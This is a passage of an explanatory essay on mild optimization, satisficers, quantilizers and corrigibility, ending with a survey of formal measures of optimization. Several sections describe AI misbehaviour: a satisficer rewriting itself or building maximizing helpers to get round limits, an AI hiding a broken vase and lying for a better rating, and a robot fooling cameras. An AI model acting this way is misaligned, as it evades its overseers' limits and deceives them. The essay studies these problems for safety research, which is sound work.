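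Adding more thresholds helps less. In a comment on the 2011 post, one reader suggested an agent with two goals, U₁ and U₂, and separate thresholds N₁ and N₂. Someone replied with a proposal to combine them into a single goal, the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂, with a threshold of zero. The combined test is stricter. If a coin toss decides which goal ends up 2 above its threshold and which ends up 1 below, the plan meets both thresholds on average but always fails the combined test. Both versions still accept an extreme plan that does well on both goals. The first reader answered that people care about hundreds of things, and that an agent satisfying many of them would find it hard to ruin the rest. This is plausible when harming one of the remaining things also harms one that the agent has to satisfy.

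### Why a satisficer might become a maximizer

The 2011 post was by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, begins with an agent that has an expected-utility target of 9 paperclips and is content once it is 90% sure of having made ten. If such an agent can rewrite its own program, he argued, it has an easy way to reach its target, which is to become a maximizer. For a utility function U,

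E(U, if the agent maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if the agent satisfices U)

Unlike a satisficer, a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, so it could use any strategy that reaches the satisficer's target, or a better one. When the satisficer's strategy is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximizer is simple, rewriting is the easier way to reach the target. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless exceptionally good rules stop them from rewriting themselves.

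The inequality assumes that the two agents have the same abilities and information and, as Armstrong notes, that nobody punishes an agent just for being a maximizer. One commenter thought a satisficer might make only modest demands, because trying to take over the world would provoke resistance. But a capable maximizer would foresee that resistance too, so the objection breaks the inequality only if others resist an agent for being a maximizer, regardless of what it does.

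Even with these assumptions, the inequality proves less than the post's title suggests. It shows that becoming a maximizer is acceptable whenever remaining a satisficer is, but not that the agent would choose to become one, since a satisficer has no preference between two acceptable plans. For a stronger conclusion, Armstrong needs cases where remaining a satisficer is not good enough.

A commenter called BruceyB gave an example in which a satisficer can reach her target only by becoming a maximizer. A contestant on a game show wants an expected 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take a prize of 9, or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer, she would take the 9, so before the toss she expects (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is too little. As a maximizer, she would wait for the 10 and expect (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target.

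The example works only for targets above 8.5. It also assumes that she takes the first adequate prize, although her rule would equally allow her to refuse the 9 and get 10. Another commenter observed that she could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the toss. She would then plan to wait for the 10, as a maximizer would. Armstrong took this as further support, since such a satisficer would behave like a maximizer in many situations. It wouldn't always, because when several strategies reach the target, the satisficer can still choose a modest one.

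The part of the argument that still holds is that a satisficer approves of its own way of deciding, but not *only* of it. It can accept a plan to build another satisficer, but it can equally accept a plan to build a maximizer. It therefore lacks reflective stability, meaning that it might choose to replace its way of deciding with another. Reflective stability later became a requirement for mild optimization. Even a satisficer that doesn't change itself can cause problems. A commenter noted that a simple way to reach a modest goal is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can, and the helper may carry on after the goal is met.

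Stricter definitions of "satisfied" have had odd results. An agent that must never let its expected utility fall below the threshold can reach the threshold and then blind itself or switch itself off, so that no new information lowers its expectation. Another commenter suggested an agent that gets utility only while the expected number of paperclips is between 8 and 11. This agent would have a reason not to create a paperclip maximizer, but it has a ceiling as well as a floor, like the agents in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024). That paper treats a kind of satisficer as the special case whose ceiling is the highest achievable value.

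### Choosing among acceptable plans

One reader of Armstrong's post complained that a satisficing agent is not well defined until someone decides how it chooses between two ways to reach its goal. Maximizers can face ties too, but exact ties for the best plan are rare, whereas a satisficer with a low threshold may have millions of acceptable plans.

Simon's answer was to take the first satisfactory option. The parcel agent's choice then depends on which satisfactory plan it considers first. With the same goal, threshold and available plans, it could either send one van or take over the traffic lights.

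When the homeowner in Simon's example takes the first satisfactory offer, the order in which buyers arrive determines which offer that is. But when a chess player takes the first winning move, Simon wrote, it is hard to predict which move that will be, because no theory predicts the order in which players examine moves. An AI that comes up with its own plans is in the same position as the chess player, so its designer has to supply a search order or accept whatever order training produces.

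Economists have found that the order of options matters for simple choice rules in general. Rubinstein and Salant (2012) describe a person who takes the first option above a threshold. The threshold may differ between Mondays and Fridays, so the person can choose differently on those days without any change in preferences. In *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality*, Salant measures a rule's complexity by the number of internal states a machine needs to carry it out. He proves that every rule simpler than utility maximization shows framing effects, meaning that the choice depends on how the options are presented. He also cites his work with Marc Meredith on local elections in California, where candidates listed first on the ballot won more often than expected.

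If the search is random, the hidden reference becomes an ordinary base distribution. Suppose the agent draws plans from a distribution B until one reaches the threshold, and let p be the total probability that B gives to acceptable plans. An acceptable plan a has probability B(a) of ending the search on the first draw, (1 − p)·B(a) of ending it on the second, and so on. Adding these up gives

Q(a) = B(a) · [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = B(a) / p

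This is exactly a quantilizer with q = p, so the quantilizer's safety bound applies and still depends on B. A plan that just reaches the threshold scores log₂(1/p) bits on the 2008 measure.

Suppose there is a fourth plan for the parcel, a messenger on foot who has a 50% chance of arriving in time. B gives the messenger probability 0.6, one van 0.3, the spare van 0.0999 and the traffic lights 0.0001. With a threshold of 0.95, p is 0.4, so the agent takes over the traffic lights once in 4,000 deliveries, and the threshold amounts to about 1.3 bits. With a threshold of 0.9995, only the traffic lights pass, so the agent takes them over every time, and the threshold amounts to about 13.3 bits.

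Picking among the acceptable plans with equal probability still means choosing B, because it uses a uniform base distribution. At a threshold of 0.95, this gives the traffic-light plan a probability of one third, but listing that plan in several versions would raise the figure. A uniform base may also favour extreme plans, because an agent that first gains control of more resources usually has more ways to finish the job.

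A tie-break can also work without probabilities. In the 2011 discussion, one commenter said that people usually want satisfaction quickly, and another replied that the agent then maximizes speed. Clearing the roads might well be the fastest way to deliver the parcel. A rule that picks whichever acceptable plan uses the least energy or computation also needs no base distribution. But the agent then minimizes that quantity as hard as it can, and somebody has to decide what counts towards it.

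## Mild optimization as an unsolved item in plans for corrigible AI

A satisficer can accept a modest plan, but its decision rule also lets it choose an extreme one. In 2015 and 2016, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI named the missing property mild optimization and put it on their lists of open problems for building AI that people can safely direct and correct. The wiki page *Corrigibility* defines a corrigible agent as one that doesn't interfere when people try to correct it or to fix mistakes they made in building it. Most goals give an agent a reason to interfere, since it can rarely achieve them after people switch it off or change its goal.

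### Painting one car pink

Yudkowsky illustrated the idea on Arbital, a website for technical explanations, with the example of an AI told to paint one car pink. A mildly optimizing AI paints the car and stops, rather than filling the galaxies with pink cars or continuing to work on the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score. He also listed other names for the property, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

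A bounded task, such as painting one car, is one that an agent can finish with limited effort and resources. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons for wanting AI that carries out only such tasks. The AI can check with its users as it works, and it needs only enough power for the task. Its designers also have to describe only one job done safely, which may be much easier than describing everything people value. Yudkowsky thought this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

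A bounded task limits what the AI has to achieve, but not how much it does to make sure it succeeds. For example, the agent that took over the traffic lights only had to deliver a parcel.

Designers could also ask for low impact, meaning the AI should change as little as possible apart from the car, but an AI can take that to extremes as well. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) discusses a proposal that compares the predicted future with the future in which the AI follows a do-nothing policy. This comparison needs its own reference, and it counts wanted effects as impact. If the AI builds somebody a house, much of its impact comes from the owner living there for years, so it can lower its impact score by building the house and keeping the owner out. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* gives worse examples, in which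 the AI freezes everything within reach or alters people's brains so that nobody notices the new paint.

A mild optimizer would be less likely to find these loopholes, because it would stop looking once its impact was fairly low. But mildness isn't enough either. If an easy way to paint the car also turned the galaxies into pink cars, an AI could choose it without trying hard. Yudkowsky therefore wanted all of these protections together. Each should be as safe as possible by itself, and if one had a flaw, the others should limit the damage.

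The 2016 agenda made mild optimization one of its eight research topics, and MIRI planned to spend about half of its research time on the agenda.

### What a definition had to do

Yudkowsky wanted a definition with an adjustable level of mildness, so that designers could allow more optimization for some tasks than for others. He also wanted the level to stay where they set it, which requires reflective stability, a property that a satisficer lacks.

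An agent can also get around its limit without rewriting itself, by building a helper, training a successor or starting some process in its surroundings that does the optimizing. Yudkowsky pointed out that even a very intelligent human, asked to do a job without unreasonable effort, might get lazy and build an AI to do it. He therefore wanted the optimization done by anything the agent creates to count against the agent's limit. Building a second AI that is just as mild could still be acceptable.

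Measuring only the agent's own effort can't meet this requirement, since the agent may be able to start a powerful helper with a single command. The agent's score must also include how hard the helper optimizes.

Suppose we limit an agent to 10 bits of optimization, and one in eight of the plans in its base distribution hands the job to an off-the-shelf optimizer. Choosing one of those plans uses 3 bits. The optimizer then picks the best of a million paint jobs. Under the agent's base distribution, a paint job that good already happens at least one time in eight, so it scores at most 3 bits. To count the optimizer's choice as another 20 bits, we need a second base distribution, in which the optimizer picks a paint job at random.

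It is also unclear which processes should count. Yudkowsky's example was a thermostat, which pushes one part of the world towards a particular temperature. Suppose a room would otherwise be equally likely to have any of 32 temperatures, and a thermostat keeps it at the best one. The thermostat then scores 5 bits each time we check. If we check every hour and treat the results as independent, it scores 120 bits a day. A limit of 100 bits would forbid an agent from installing a thermostat, but allow it to use the 23-bit painting helper, or a dangerous helper that needs to succeed only once.

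Taylor and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard because "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization". They mentioned some related metrics, including Legg and Marcus Hutter's "universal intelligence" and empowerment, a measure of an agent's influence, but they knew of no attempt to use such metrics to limit a system. Yudkowsky's 2008 measure could quantify optimization, but only after somebody had chosen a base distribution.

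Engineers were already limiting optimization in practice. They stopped training some models early to keep them from fitting their data too closely. Game designers restricted how many moves ahead a chess program could search so that people would enjoy playing against it. Both methods limit effort, and the chess limit works partly because the program can't build a second chess program to search further. Taylor and colleagues thought that if researchers could design an AI with no incentive to modify itself or outsource its computation, they might simply adjust its abilities until its results were good enough.

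They also proposed a test that doesn't require a definition of mildness. Researchers would build Atari-style games with glitches that only a clever sequence of moves could exploit, and look for methods that score well without using the glitches. This is a sensible way to compare methods, but because the testers know where they put the glitches, a good result would be weaker evidence about loopholes nobody had noticed.

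### Partial credit for quantilizers

Yudkowsky thought that quantilizers made some progress on reflective stability. Nothing limits how often a satisficer builds powerful optimizers, but a quantilizer rarely builds them if doing so is rare under the base distribution. With q = 0.01, an action with a one-in-a-billion chance under the base distribution has at most a one-in-ten-million chance under the quantilizer.

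How much this helps depends on the base distribution. If one in a hundred of the plans people normally use hands the work to a powerful optimizer, and these plans get the best results, the same quantilizer will always choose one of them.

For Taylor and colleagues, the main problem was to find a base distribution from which a random plan is safe and a random plan in the top 1% is likely to solve the task. This is much more difficult for hard tasks. If only one random plan in a billion cures a disease, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion to be confident of a cure, and its safety bound then allows a billion times the base's expected harm. In their agenda, they suggested extending quantilizers to cases where the base is hard to specify, but they didn't explain how.

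Yudkowsky also worried that, in the long run, a quantilizer would tend to choose policies that fall short of a good future if such a future is very improbable given how things stand now. Demski, who had proposed a more elaborate design built from quantilizers, also came to suspect, in *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

### The rule against looking for the best solution

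Yudkowsky returned to the subject in June 2022 with *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. Some readers had claimed that plenty of other people could have written his recent list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, so he invited them to try something similar by listing principles for an AI that carries out a single task without destroying the world. He was about to publish his own list in a novel he was co-writing, in which a more careful civilization has worked out how to build a limited AI in an emergency.

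The list's rule on mild optimization requires every part of the AI to look only for an adequate solution to a problem, never the best one, and to stop once it finds one. The rule exempts small formal problems that the designers know in advance, but not problems that the AI understands through a learned model. For example, the AI might be allowed to find the shortest route through a fixed table of distances, but it would not be allowed to look for the best way to get a person across a real city.

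Yudkowsky's reason was that a very hard search ends up at an extreme solution. Pushing one quality to an extreme also pushes correlated qualities to extremes, and extreme conditions are more likely to break something. For example, a search for the fastest-drying paint might find one that is also the most flammable.

The list applies similar limits at every level of the AI's thinking. An AI that needs examples of a category lists ten instead of trying to list them all. If it needs a strategy, it thinks until it finds one or five minutes have passed. These limits don't require a base distribution. But a time limit only restricts how long the AI thinks, and a faster computer can do much more in five minutes.

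Yudkowsky also wanted designers to specify that a 99.9% chance of success is as good as 99.99%. Like any threshold, this does not determine which of the acceptable plans the AI will choose.

The list's "conservatism" rule deals with this problem more directly. If an ordinary banana can solve a problem, the AI should use one instead of a genetically engineered superbanana. More generally, it should choose a solution that is unsurprising relative to its own probability distribution, but not the *least* surprising one, because that would be another extreme.

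This brings back a base distribution, although no designer has to write it down. A natural way to measure a solution's surprise is the base-2 logarithm of one over its probability. Suppose the AI assigns probability 1/2 to a spray gun, 1/4 to a roller and one in a billion to a swarm of self-replicating painting machines. Their scores are 1 bit, 2 bits and about 30 bits, so a limit of 5 bits rules out the swarm. But if we replace the spray gun with 1,024 equally likely ways of moving it, each scores 11 bits, and the limit rules out every way of using the spray gun. The AI therefore needs some way to decide which solutions count as the same.

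It is also unclear what these probabilities should describe. If they describe what people would do, the AI stays close to human behaviour, much as a quantilizer with a human base does. If they describe what the AI predicts it will do itself, the rule becomes circular, because an AI that predicts it will release self-replicating machines won't rate that action as improbable. An earlier proposal on Arbital, a version of conservative planning, avoids the circularity by having the AI stick to plans similar to ones that people have already approved, or to events that already happen around it. It would make a burrito by cooking instead of by nanotechnology. This rule is clearer, but somebody has to choose the examples and decide what counts as similar.

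### Other answers to the invitation

Several people accepted the invitation, and their lists handled mildness in different ways. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked for "No more optimization than needed (i.e. quantilize)", along with no more resources, computation or detailed reasoning than necessary. Quantilizing makes "no more than needed" exact only relative to a base distribution. Wentworth also warned that his principles were for designers, and that some would be dangerous as targets for the AI itself.

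Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, proposed a penalty on reasoning. The AI would lose some utility every time a bit flipped inside the system, and the penalty would start very small and rise steeply. It measures effort and needs no base distribution. A reader objected that it might mostly penalize the ability to handle unfamiliar situations, since looking up stored answers is the way to handle familiar inputs with the fewest bit flips. The penalty would also miss the work of a helper running on another computer, unless the designers counted that computer as part of the system.

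In his list, Lauro Langosco allowed the AI to do anything that completes the task with more than, say, 99% probability. He also wrote that the AI should not "optimize too hard", but was not sure how to state this better. As an example of reflective stability, he described an AI that might read a probability textbook while working and learn the standard arguments for maximizing expected value, but should not change its behaviour as a result. Elsewhere on the list, he wanted the AI to stay near what a corrigible and unusually competent human would do, without making the distance as small as possible. This human reference is much like a base distribution.

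The answers are a small sample, and most of their writers spent no more than a few hours on them. Still, the people who wanted a limit on optimization relied on quantilizers or limits on effort, or admitted that they couldn't define it. Six years after the agenda, people included mild optimization in their plans but still had trouble defining it.

### One target instead of a list

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thought that a list of principles was the wrong way to approach corrigibility. He saw a natural gap between corrigible and incorrigible behaviour. Suppose an AI breaks a vase while cleaning somebody's house. If it admits this, it gets a fairly good rating. If it makes a weak attempt to hide the damage, the owner finds out and rates it worse. If it buys an identical vase and lies convincingly, it gets the best rating. Failed attempts at deception, which get the worst rating,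 therefore separate honest behaviour from successful deception.

If training could keep an AI on the honest side of this gap, designers might not need a separate definition of mildness. Christiano had made a related argument in the comments on Arbital, suggesting that people could reject plans with huge side effects and the AI could learn from their judgements. Researchers would then work only on whatever turned out to be hard to learn. Yudkowsky worried that the difference between their views might not be testable until it was too late to fix a mistake.

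Christiano also gave an example of what can go wrong. Researchers had trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot, and then to bring about that result. The robot positioned the block so that it looked to the cameras as if it were in the slot when it was actually far away. Christiano thought the researchers then solved the problem by adding information about the positions of the robot's joints. His example partly supports both sides, because better feedback fixed the mistake, but only after the robot had optimized the learned test instead of the result people wanted.

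One reader restated the vase example in terms of optimization strength, saying that as an AI optimizes harder for good ratings, it gets better both at its task and at fooling the person who rates it. The gap between these two kinds of behaviour then protects people only if something prevents the AI from crossing it. Christiano replied that he wasn't offering a formal separation between the two, and that writing one down would probably solve the problem. Kulveit suggested that a good principle could make the gap wider or harder to cross. On that view, mildness is one of several barriers, and it needs a definition that works even when the others fail.

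Max Harms, a MIRI researcher working independently on this agenda, made the fullest case for training an AI for corrigibility alone. In *0. CAST* ("corrigibility as singular target"), Harms (2024) argued that corrigibility is a simple property that produces obedience, conservatism, low impact and willingness to be shut down, and that another top-level goal could give the AI a reason to resist correction. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, describe the corrigibility goal as empowering chosen people to guide, correct and control the AI.

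Harms agreed that a corrigible AI should optimize mildly, and he wondered how Yudkowsky's conservatism rule differed from mild optimization. But he thought someone who understood corrigibility could derive such properties from it. On this view, mildness doesn't need a separate formula. An AI that understood its goal would stop after painting one car because painting more would take decisions away from the people it works for.

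A critic preferred to keep the list, because each item limits the harm if developers miss the target. A supporter of Harms's approach replied that users can give the AI the same list as standing orders, as long as corrigibility takes priority in any conflict. This would help an AI that basically understands corrigibility but makes mistakes in unusual cases. It would protect much less against an AI that has learned the wrong goal, since that AI would use its mistaken idea of corrigibility to interpret the order to optimize mildly and to decide when to override it.

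*Simplifying Corrigibility* (2024), a response to Harms, recommends the opposite approach of cutting corrigibility down to a bare minimum and solving that. A minimal version that covered only accepting correction would not include mildness, so anyone who wanted an AI to stop after one car would have to define and build that property separately.

Harms's approach also leaves open how hard an AI should pursue corrigibility. He accepted that being corrigible is naturally an unbounded task, and suggested that an AI with spare thinking time should use it to look for ways to empower the people it answers to. This may be fine if developers get the target exactly right, but a slightly wrong target is another proxy, and optimizing it harder makes the error more dangerous. Harms later added a note to *0. CAST* that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically had "failed catastrophically". He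 also found flaws in his argument that a nearly corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible as people corrected it. He still thinks parts of the approach are valuable, but these problems strengthen the case for a limit on optimization that works even when the target is wrong.

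## Definitions from physical systems and from coding, 2020 to 2023

The plans for corrigible AI needed a measure of optimization that nobody had. Between 2020 and 2023, several researchers returned to the more basic question of what optimization is and looked for answers in physics and coding theory instead of in lists of an agent's options. They did not agree. *Defining optimization*, a page by the research group Dovetail, says the field still has no accepted formal definition and that people tend to feel they know optimization when they see it.

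### A small target and a broad basin

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) starts with a short computer program that finds the square root of two. The program repeatedly calculates which direction would reduce the error in its current estimate and takes a small step that way. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, later steps correct for the change and the program still arrives at the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result.

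Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. The definition applies to the whole system, so nobody has to decide which part does the optimizing. A tree counts, because it grows towards full size from many starting conditions and recovers from losing branches. A satellite doesn't, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water molecules in a small region, but it doesn't count either, because a molecule moved outside the bottle doesn't tend to go back in.

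This definition doesn't include an explicit base distribution, but "small" and "broad" compare sizes, and the square-root program shows how much those comparisons depend on the way we measure size. Flint takes the program's basin to be every number the computer can store, but with the step size in his code, the basin is narrower. A starting value between 0 and about 15.8 leads to the square root of two, a start of 16 leads to minus the square root of two, and a start of 23 makes the estimate grow without limit.

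Whether the stretch from 0 to 15.8 is broad depends on the measure. It contains about a quarter of all the numbers that the usual 64-bit format can store, because those numbers are most densely spaced near zero. But its length is a tiny fraction of the format's full range, which extends to about 10^308 in each direction.

Comparing the target with the basin has the same problem, because the result depends on the base distribution. The program stops once its estimate is within about 6 × 10^-10 of the root. The stretch from 0 to 15.8 is about 13 billion times as large as this target by length, or 34 bits, and about 800 billion times as large by count of stored numbers, or 40 bits. The first figure uses a uniform base distribution over lengths, and the second uses one over stored numbers.

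Flint himself relies on a count like this when he asks whether the universe is an optimizing system. The universe tends towards disorder, so disorder might be its target. He answers that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are disordered, which makes the target almost as large as the basin. He supports this by imagining an arrangement sampled at random.

Comparing systems by robustness also requires weighting the disturbances. Flint measures robustness by the number of dimensions along which a system can absorb a disturbance, and by how large the disturbance can be. He compares a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it there. The robot can lift the ball over a barrier, so he considers the second system more robust and a stronger case of optimization. But he also notes that the robot adds new ways to fail, since changing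 one bit of its memory might disable it or make it carry the ball uphill. Which system is more robust overall therefore depends on how common barriers are relative to memory faults, or on how much we decide each should matter.

Alex Altair of Dovetail later sketched a test of robustness for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The test would start with a pattern that repeatedly produces small moving shapes, flip one cell, run the grid for 1,000 steps and count the shapes, then do the same for every other cell. This would give a definite result, but only because it treats all single flips as equally important and leaves out flips of several cells at once.

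A critical review of Flint's essay argued that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a system that stays inside its basin after a disturbance will reach the target anyway. Without the clause, the definition describes an attractor, a standard idea in dynamical systems theory. The reviewer's larger complaint was that Flint's definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in, whereas a system that steers only one world might be a pandemic or runaway global warming. I find nothing in the definition that separates those risks from AI by strength alone, since each can have a very broad basin.

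### Movement up an ordering

Altair explicitly accepts that a measure of optimization needs a distribution. His *draft introduction to optimization* defines optimization as the state of a system moving up an ordering. The ordering can be any ranking of states, and nothing in the system has to want anything. For a probe rolling into a crater, the ordering ranks lower positions above higher ones.

What Altair calls the absolute optimization of a state x is its score on the 2008 measure. If p is the base distribution over states, and p_x is the total probability of those that rank at least as high as x, the score is

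Ω(x) = log₂(1 / p_x)

A state in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit even if it came about by chance. Altair was uneasy about that, and expected to rely on relative optimization, which compares a starting state x with a later state y:

Ω(y|x) = Ω(y) − Ω(x) = log₂(p_x / p_y)

A system that stays where it is scores zero, and one that moves down the ordering gets a negative score.

Suppose a thermostat cools a room from 28°C to 21°C, and temperatures closer to 20°C rank higher. Let p be uniform from 0°C to 40°C. Every temperature from 12°C to 28°C ranks at least as high as the starting one, so p_x is 16/40. Only temperatures from 19°C to 21°C rank at least as high as the final one, so p_y is 2/40. The absolute scores are 1.3 and 4.3 bits, and the relative score is 3 bits.

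Spreading p evenly from −50°C to 50°C gives the same 3 bits, because the size of the whole range cancels. The relative score improves on the absolute score, which would change, but it still depends on how p divides its probability between the two regions. If p describes a building where rooms are always within 8 degrees of 20°C, and within one degree 90% of the time, the same cooling scores only 0.15 bits.

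Altair's own example is a foggy planet covered in craters. Probes that land there roll towards each other, which surprises someone who can't see the ground but not someone with a map. He concludes that the amount of optimization is "relative to what you care about measuring against".

Some systems move up an ordering without any help, so Altair also defines a counterfactual version. Write f_t(x) for the state that x turns into after time t, and let X be a set of possible starting states. Then

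Ω_cf(x, t) = Ω(f_t(x)|x) − average over all x′ in X of Ω(f_t(x′)|x′)

The average represents what the system does by default, so the score depends on which states X contains. Suppose a thermostat always removes seven-eighths of the gap between the room and 20°C. Under the even spread, it scores 3 bits from any starting temperature other than 20°C. If X varies only the temperature, the average is also 3 bits, and the thermostat's counterfactual optimization is zero. For it to score above zero, X must include states in which the thermostat is off. If it is off in half the states, and the temperature doesn't change in those, the average is 1.5 bits and the working thermostat's counterfactual optimization is 1.5 bits. Altair suggested using all possible starting states or a statistical sample, but an equal-weighted average over a set is another uniform base distribution.

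Altair explained why he prefers orderings in the discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. Agents need utilities to choose between gambles, but natural selection involves no such choice, so he does not treat utilities as a requirement for optimization in general. *Order-theoretic optimization*, another Dovetail page, adds that more general theorems rely on fewer assumptions about the world.

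This is a good reason for a theory that has to cover craters and evolution. But an ordering is less helpful for limiting an AI, which constantly chooses between gambles. As Altair confirmed to a reader of his draft, an ordering can't measure how bad a state is, so we can't use it to decide whether a slightly better result is worth a 1% risk of catastrophe.

### Shorter descriptions of the world

*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (Wentworth, 2021) also uses utilities, but gets bits from them through a code that represents each possible state of the world by a string of bits. An efficient code uses short strings for states that are probable under some model M, and the ideal length for a state x is −log₂ M(x).

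Wentworth holds the model M fixed and treats optimization as changing the world to fit M, whereas engineers normally choose M to fit the world. If M gives high probability to worlds that contain a finished house, builders who turn a pile of timber into a house shorten the description of the world under M.

Any utility function U on a finite set of states yields a suitable model:

M(x) = 2^U(x) / Z

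Here Z is the sum of 2^U(x) over all states, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

−log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − U(x)

The expected code length of a plan's outcomes is log₂ Z minus the plan's expected utility. Because log₂ Z is the same for every plan, the plan with the highest expected utility also has the shortest expected code length.

The equivalence is exact, and it suggests measuring optimization by the number of bits saved. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 1 and 2, their code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits, so moving from the worst to the best saves 2 bits. Doubling the utilities to 0, 2 and 4 leaves every preference unchanged, but the lengths become 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, and the same move saves 4 bits. Wentworth noted in his derivation that utilities can be rescaled this way, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* concluded that the extra bits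 are just extra units of utility.

In an example from the comments on Wentworth's post, the world has 2^100 possible states, and an agent dislikes a random quarter of them. If all states are equally likely at first and the agent reliably avoids the ones it dislikes, it scores 0.42 bits on the 2008 measure. The expected code length falls by 0.25 bits if the utilities are 0 and 1, and by 25 bits if they are 0 and 100.

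The formula for M still has a base distribution, because it is the KL-penalty formula with a uniform base. But the bits *saved* don't depend on that base. If someone replaces "wait" with 1,024 equally good lengths of waiting, log₂ Z rises and every code gets longer by the same amount, so the savings don't change. Wentworth's approach therefore solves the relisting problem but leaves the unit undefined.

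The same property helps with utilities with no upper limit. A reader asked how code lengths, which can't go below zero, could represent an agent that always wants more paperclips. For such an agent, Z and every code length are infinite. Wentworth answered that each length can be measured from a common reference point, since only the differences affect the agent's choices.

A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* suspected that real systems don't always take the best option, but favour better options by an amount that depends on the scale of their utilities. Behaviour could then supply the missing unit of utility, but only for a fixed list of options. Suppose an agent picks the better of two options four times in five. If its probabilities are proportional to 2^U(x), the options' utilities must differ by 2 units, because the odds are 4 to 1. This assumes that the agent would choose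 equally often between equally good options on that list. If the list instead shows the better option as four equivalent versions, each with a probability of one in five, all five entries are equally likely and the difference falls to zero. A perfect maximizer would never pick the worse option, so the difference would have to be infinite.

### A thermostat with and without feedback

Bostock, another LessWrong contributor, wanted a definition that would work in a fully deterministic world and wouldn't need a "null" action for comparison. An early version still required a starting distribution. It compared how unpredictable a room and its thermostat became when their initial states were correlated and when they were independent. A later version uses a causal network, a map of which quantities influence which others, and compares three runs of the same system.

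In the earlier room example, the thermostat removes half of the remaining gap to 20°C every hour. In the first run, the temperature goes from 28°C to 24, 22 and then 21. The second run starts 0.8 degrees warmer, at 28.8, and the thermostat responds to the extra heat, so the temperature falls to 24.4, 22.2 and then 21.1. The third run also starts at 28.8, but the thermostat repeats its actions from the first run, cooling the room by 4, 2 and 1 degrees, so the room ends at 21.8.

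With feedback, the disturbance of 0.8 degrees shrinks to 0.1. Without feedback it stays at 0.8. The ratio is 1/8, and the thermostat scores −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. In general, let n be the quantity that we disturb, m a later quantity, and A the part of the system whose optimization we want to measure. Bostock's formula is

Op = −log | (∂m/∂n when A responds) / (∂m/∂n when A repeats its original behaviour) |

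The derivatives give the effect of a very small disturbance. A positive score means A's responses shrink the disturbance, and a negative score means they amplify it. In Bostock's simulations, doubling the strength of a weak thermostat doubled its score, and adding large outside temperature swings did not change the score.

This measure uses no probabilities. It also avoids the coordinate problem of the 2008 measure. For a tiny disturbance, replacing a quantity with its square multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, which cancels.

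A counterfactual takes the place of the base distribution. Someone has to supply the causal network, decide where A ends and choose n and m. The third run is still easier to define than a world without the thermostat, because the thermostat stays in place and only loses its information about the disturbance. An engineer could carry out that run by recording the thermostat's commands and playing them back.

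The measure is local, which is a problem because real thermostats have a maximum power. In a very hot room, the cooling runs at full power whether the temperature is 40°C or 40.1°C, so the thermostat doesn't respond to a small disturbance and scores zero while it is working hardest. Bostock therefore calculated one minus the ratio for every starting temperature from 5 to 45 degrees and added up the results. For a thermostat that can change the temperature by one degree per unit of time, the total after ten units was about 20, and halving the power halved it. These figures make sense, but the sum gives every degree equal weight, which brings back a uniform base distribution over a temperature scale and range that somebody chose.

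Bostock also tried the measure on the Lorenz system, three linked equations known for chaotic behaviour. With settings that make all three quantities settle at zero, some scores were still negative. Bostock considered this correct, since a system can settle down without one part steering the others. In the chaotic case, the scores fluctuated wildly.

### Progress, sensitivity and limits on an agent

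The thermostat example can show how three of these measures differ. The table gives scores in bits. Altair's relative optimization is calculated with the even temperature distribution, and Wentworth's code with a utility that falls by one unit for every degree away from 20°C.

| Case | Relative optimization | Code length saved | Bostock's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The thermostat cools the room from 28°C to 21°C | 3 | 7 | 3 |
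| The thermostat is off, and the weather cools the room from 28°C to 21°C | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| The thermostat is on, and the room stays at 20°C | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Altair's and Wentworth's measures record progress regardless of its cause. Bostock's records how strongly the thermostat would react to a disturbance, even when no correction is needed. Flint's definition gives no single score, but it would count the room with a working thermostat as an optimizing system in both the first and third cases.

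None of the four definitions could serve as a limit on an agent as it stands. A cap on relative optimization stops the agent from reaching states above a certain rank, but it doesn't restrict the means the agent uses. The AI that builds a Dyson sphere to guarantee the result of a coin toss would still satisfy the cap. A cap on the code length saved is a cap on the utility gained, and rescaling the utilities changes how strict it is.

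A cap on Bostock's measure would forbid a thermostat that corrects every disturbance completely, since the ratio is then zero and the score is infinite, but it would permit an agent that pushes at full power regardless of what happens. For the agent delivering a parcel, the score may be undefined, because a tiny disturbance usually makes no difference to whether the parcel arrives, with or without feedback, and the formula then divides zero by zero.

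Robustness is closer to what people fear, which is an agent that reaches its goal whatever anyone does to stop it. But a cap on total robustness would also make the agent worse at coping with ordinary obstacles such as flat tyres and closed roads. Designers could instead name disturbances that must always stop the agent, such as somebody pressing its off switch. This rule needs no weights or base distribution, but it wouldn't make the agent mild, since an AI could obey it and still keep painting cars pink until somebody pressed the switch.

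## The impossibility result of 2023 and the measure that avoids it

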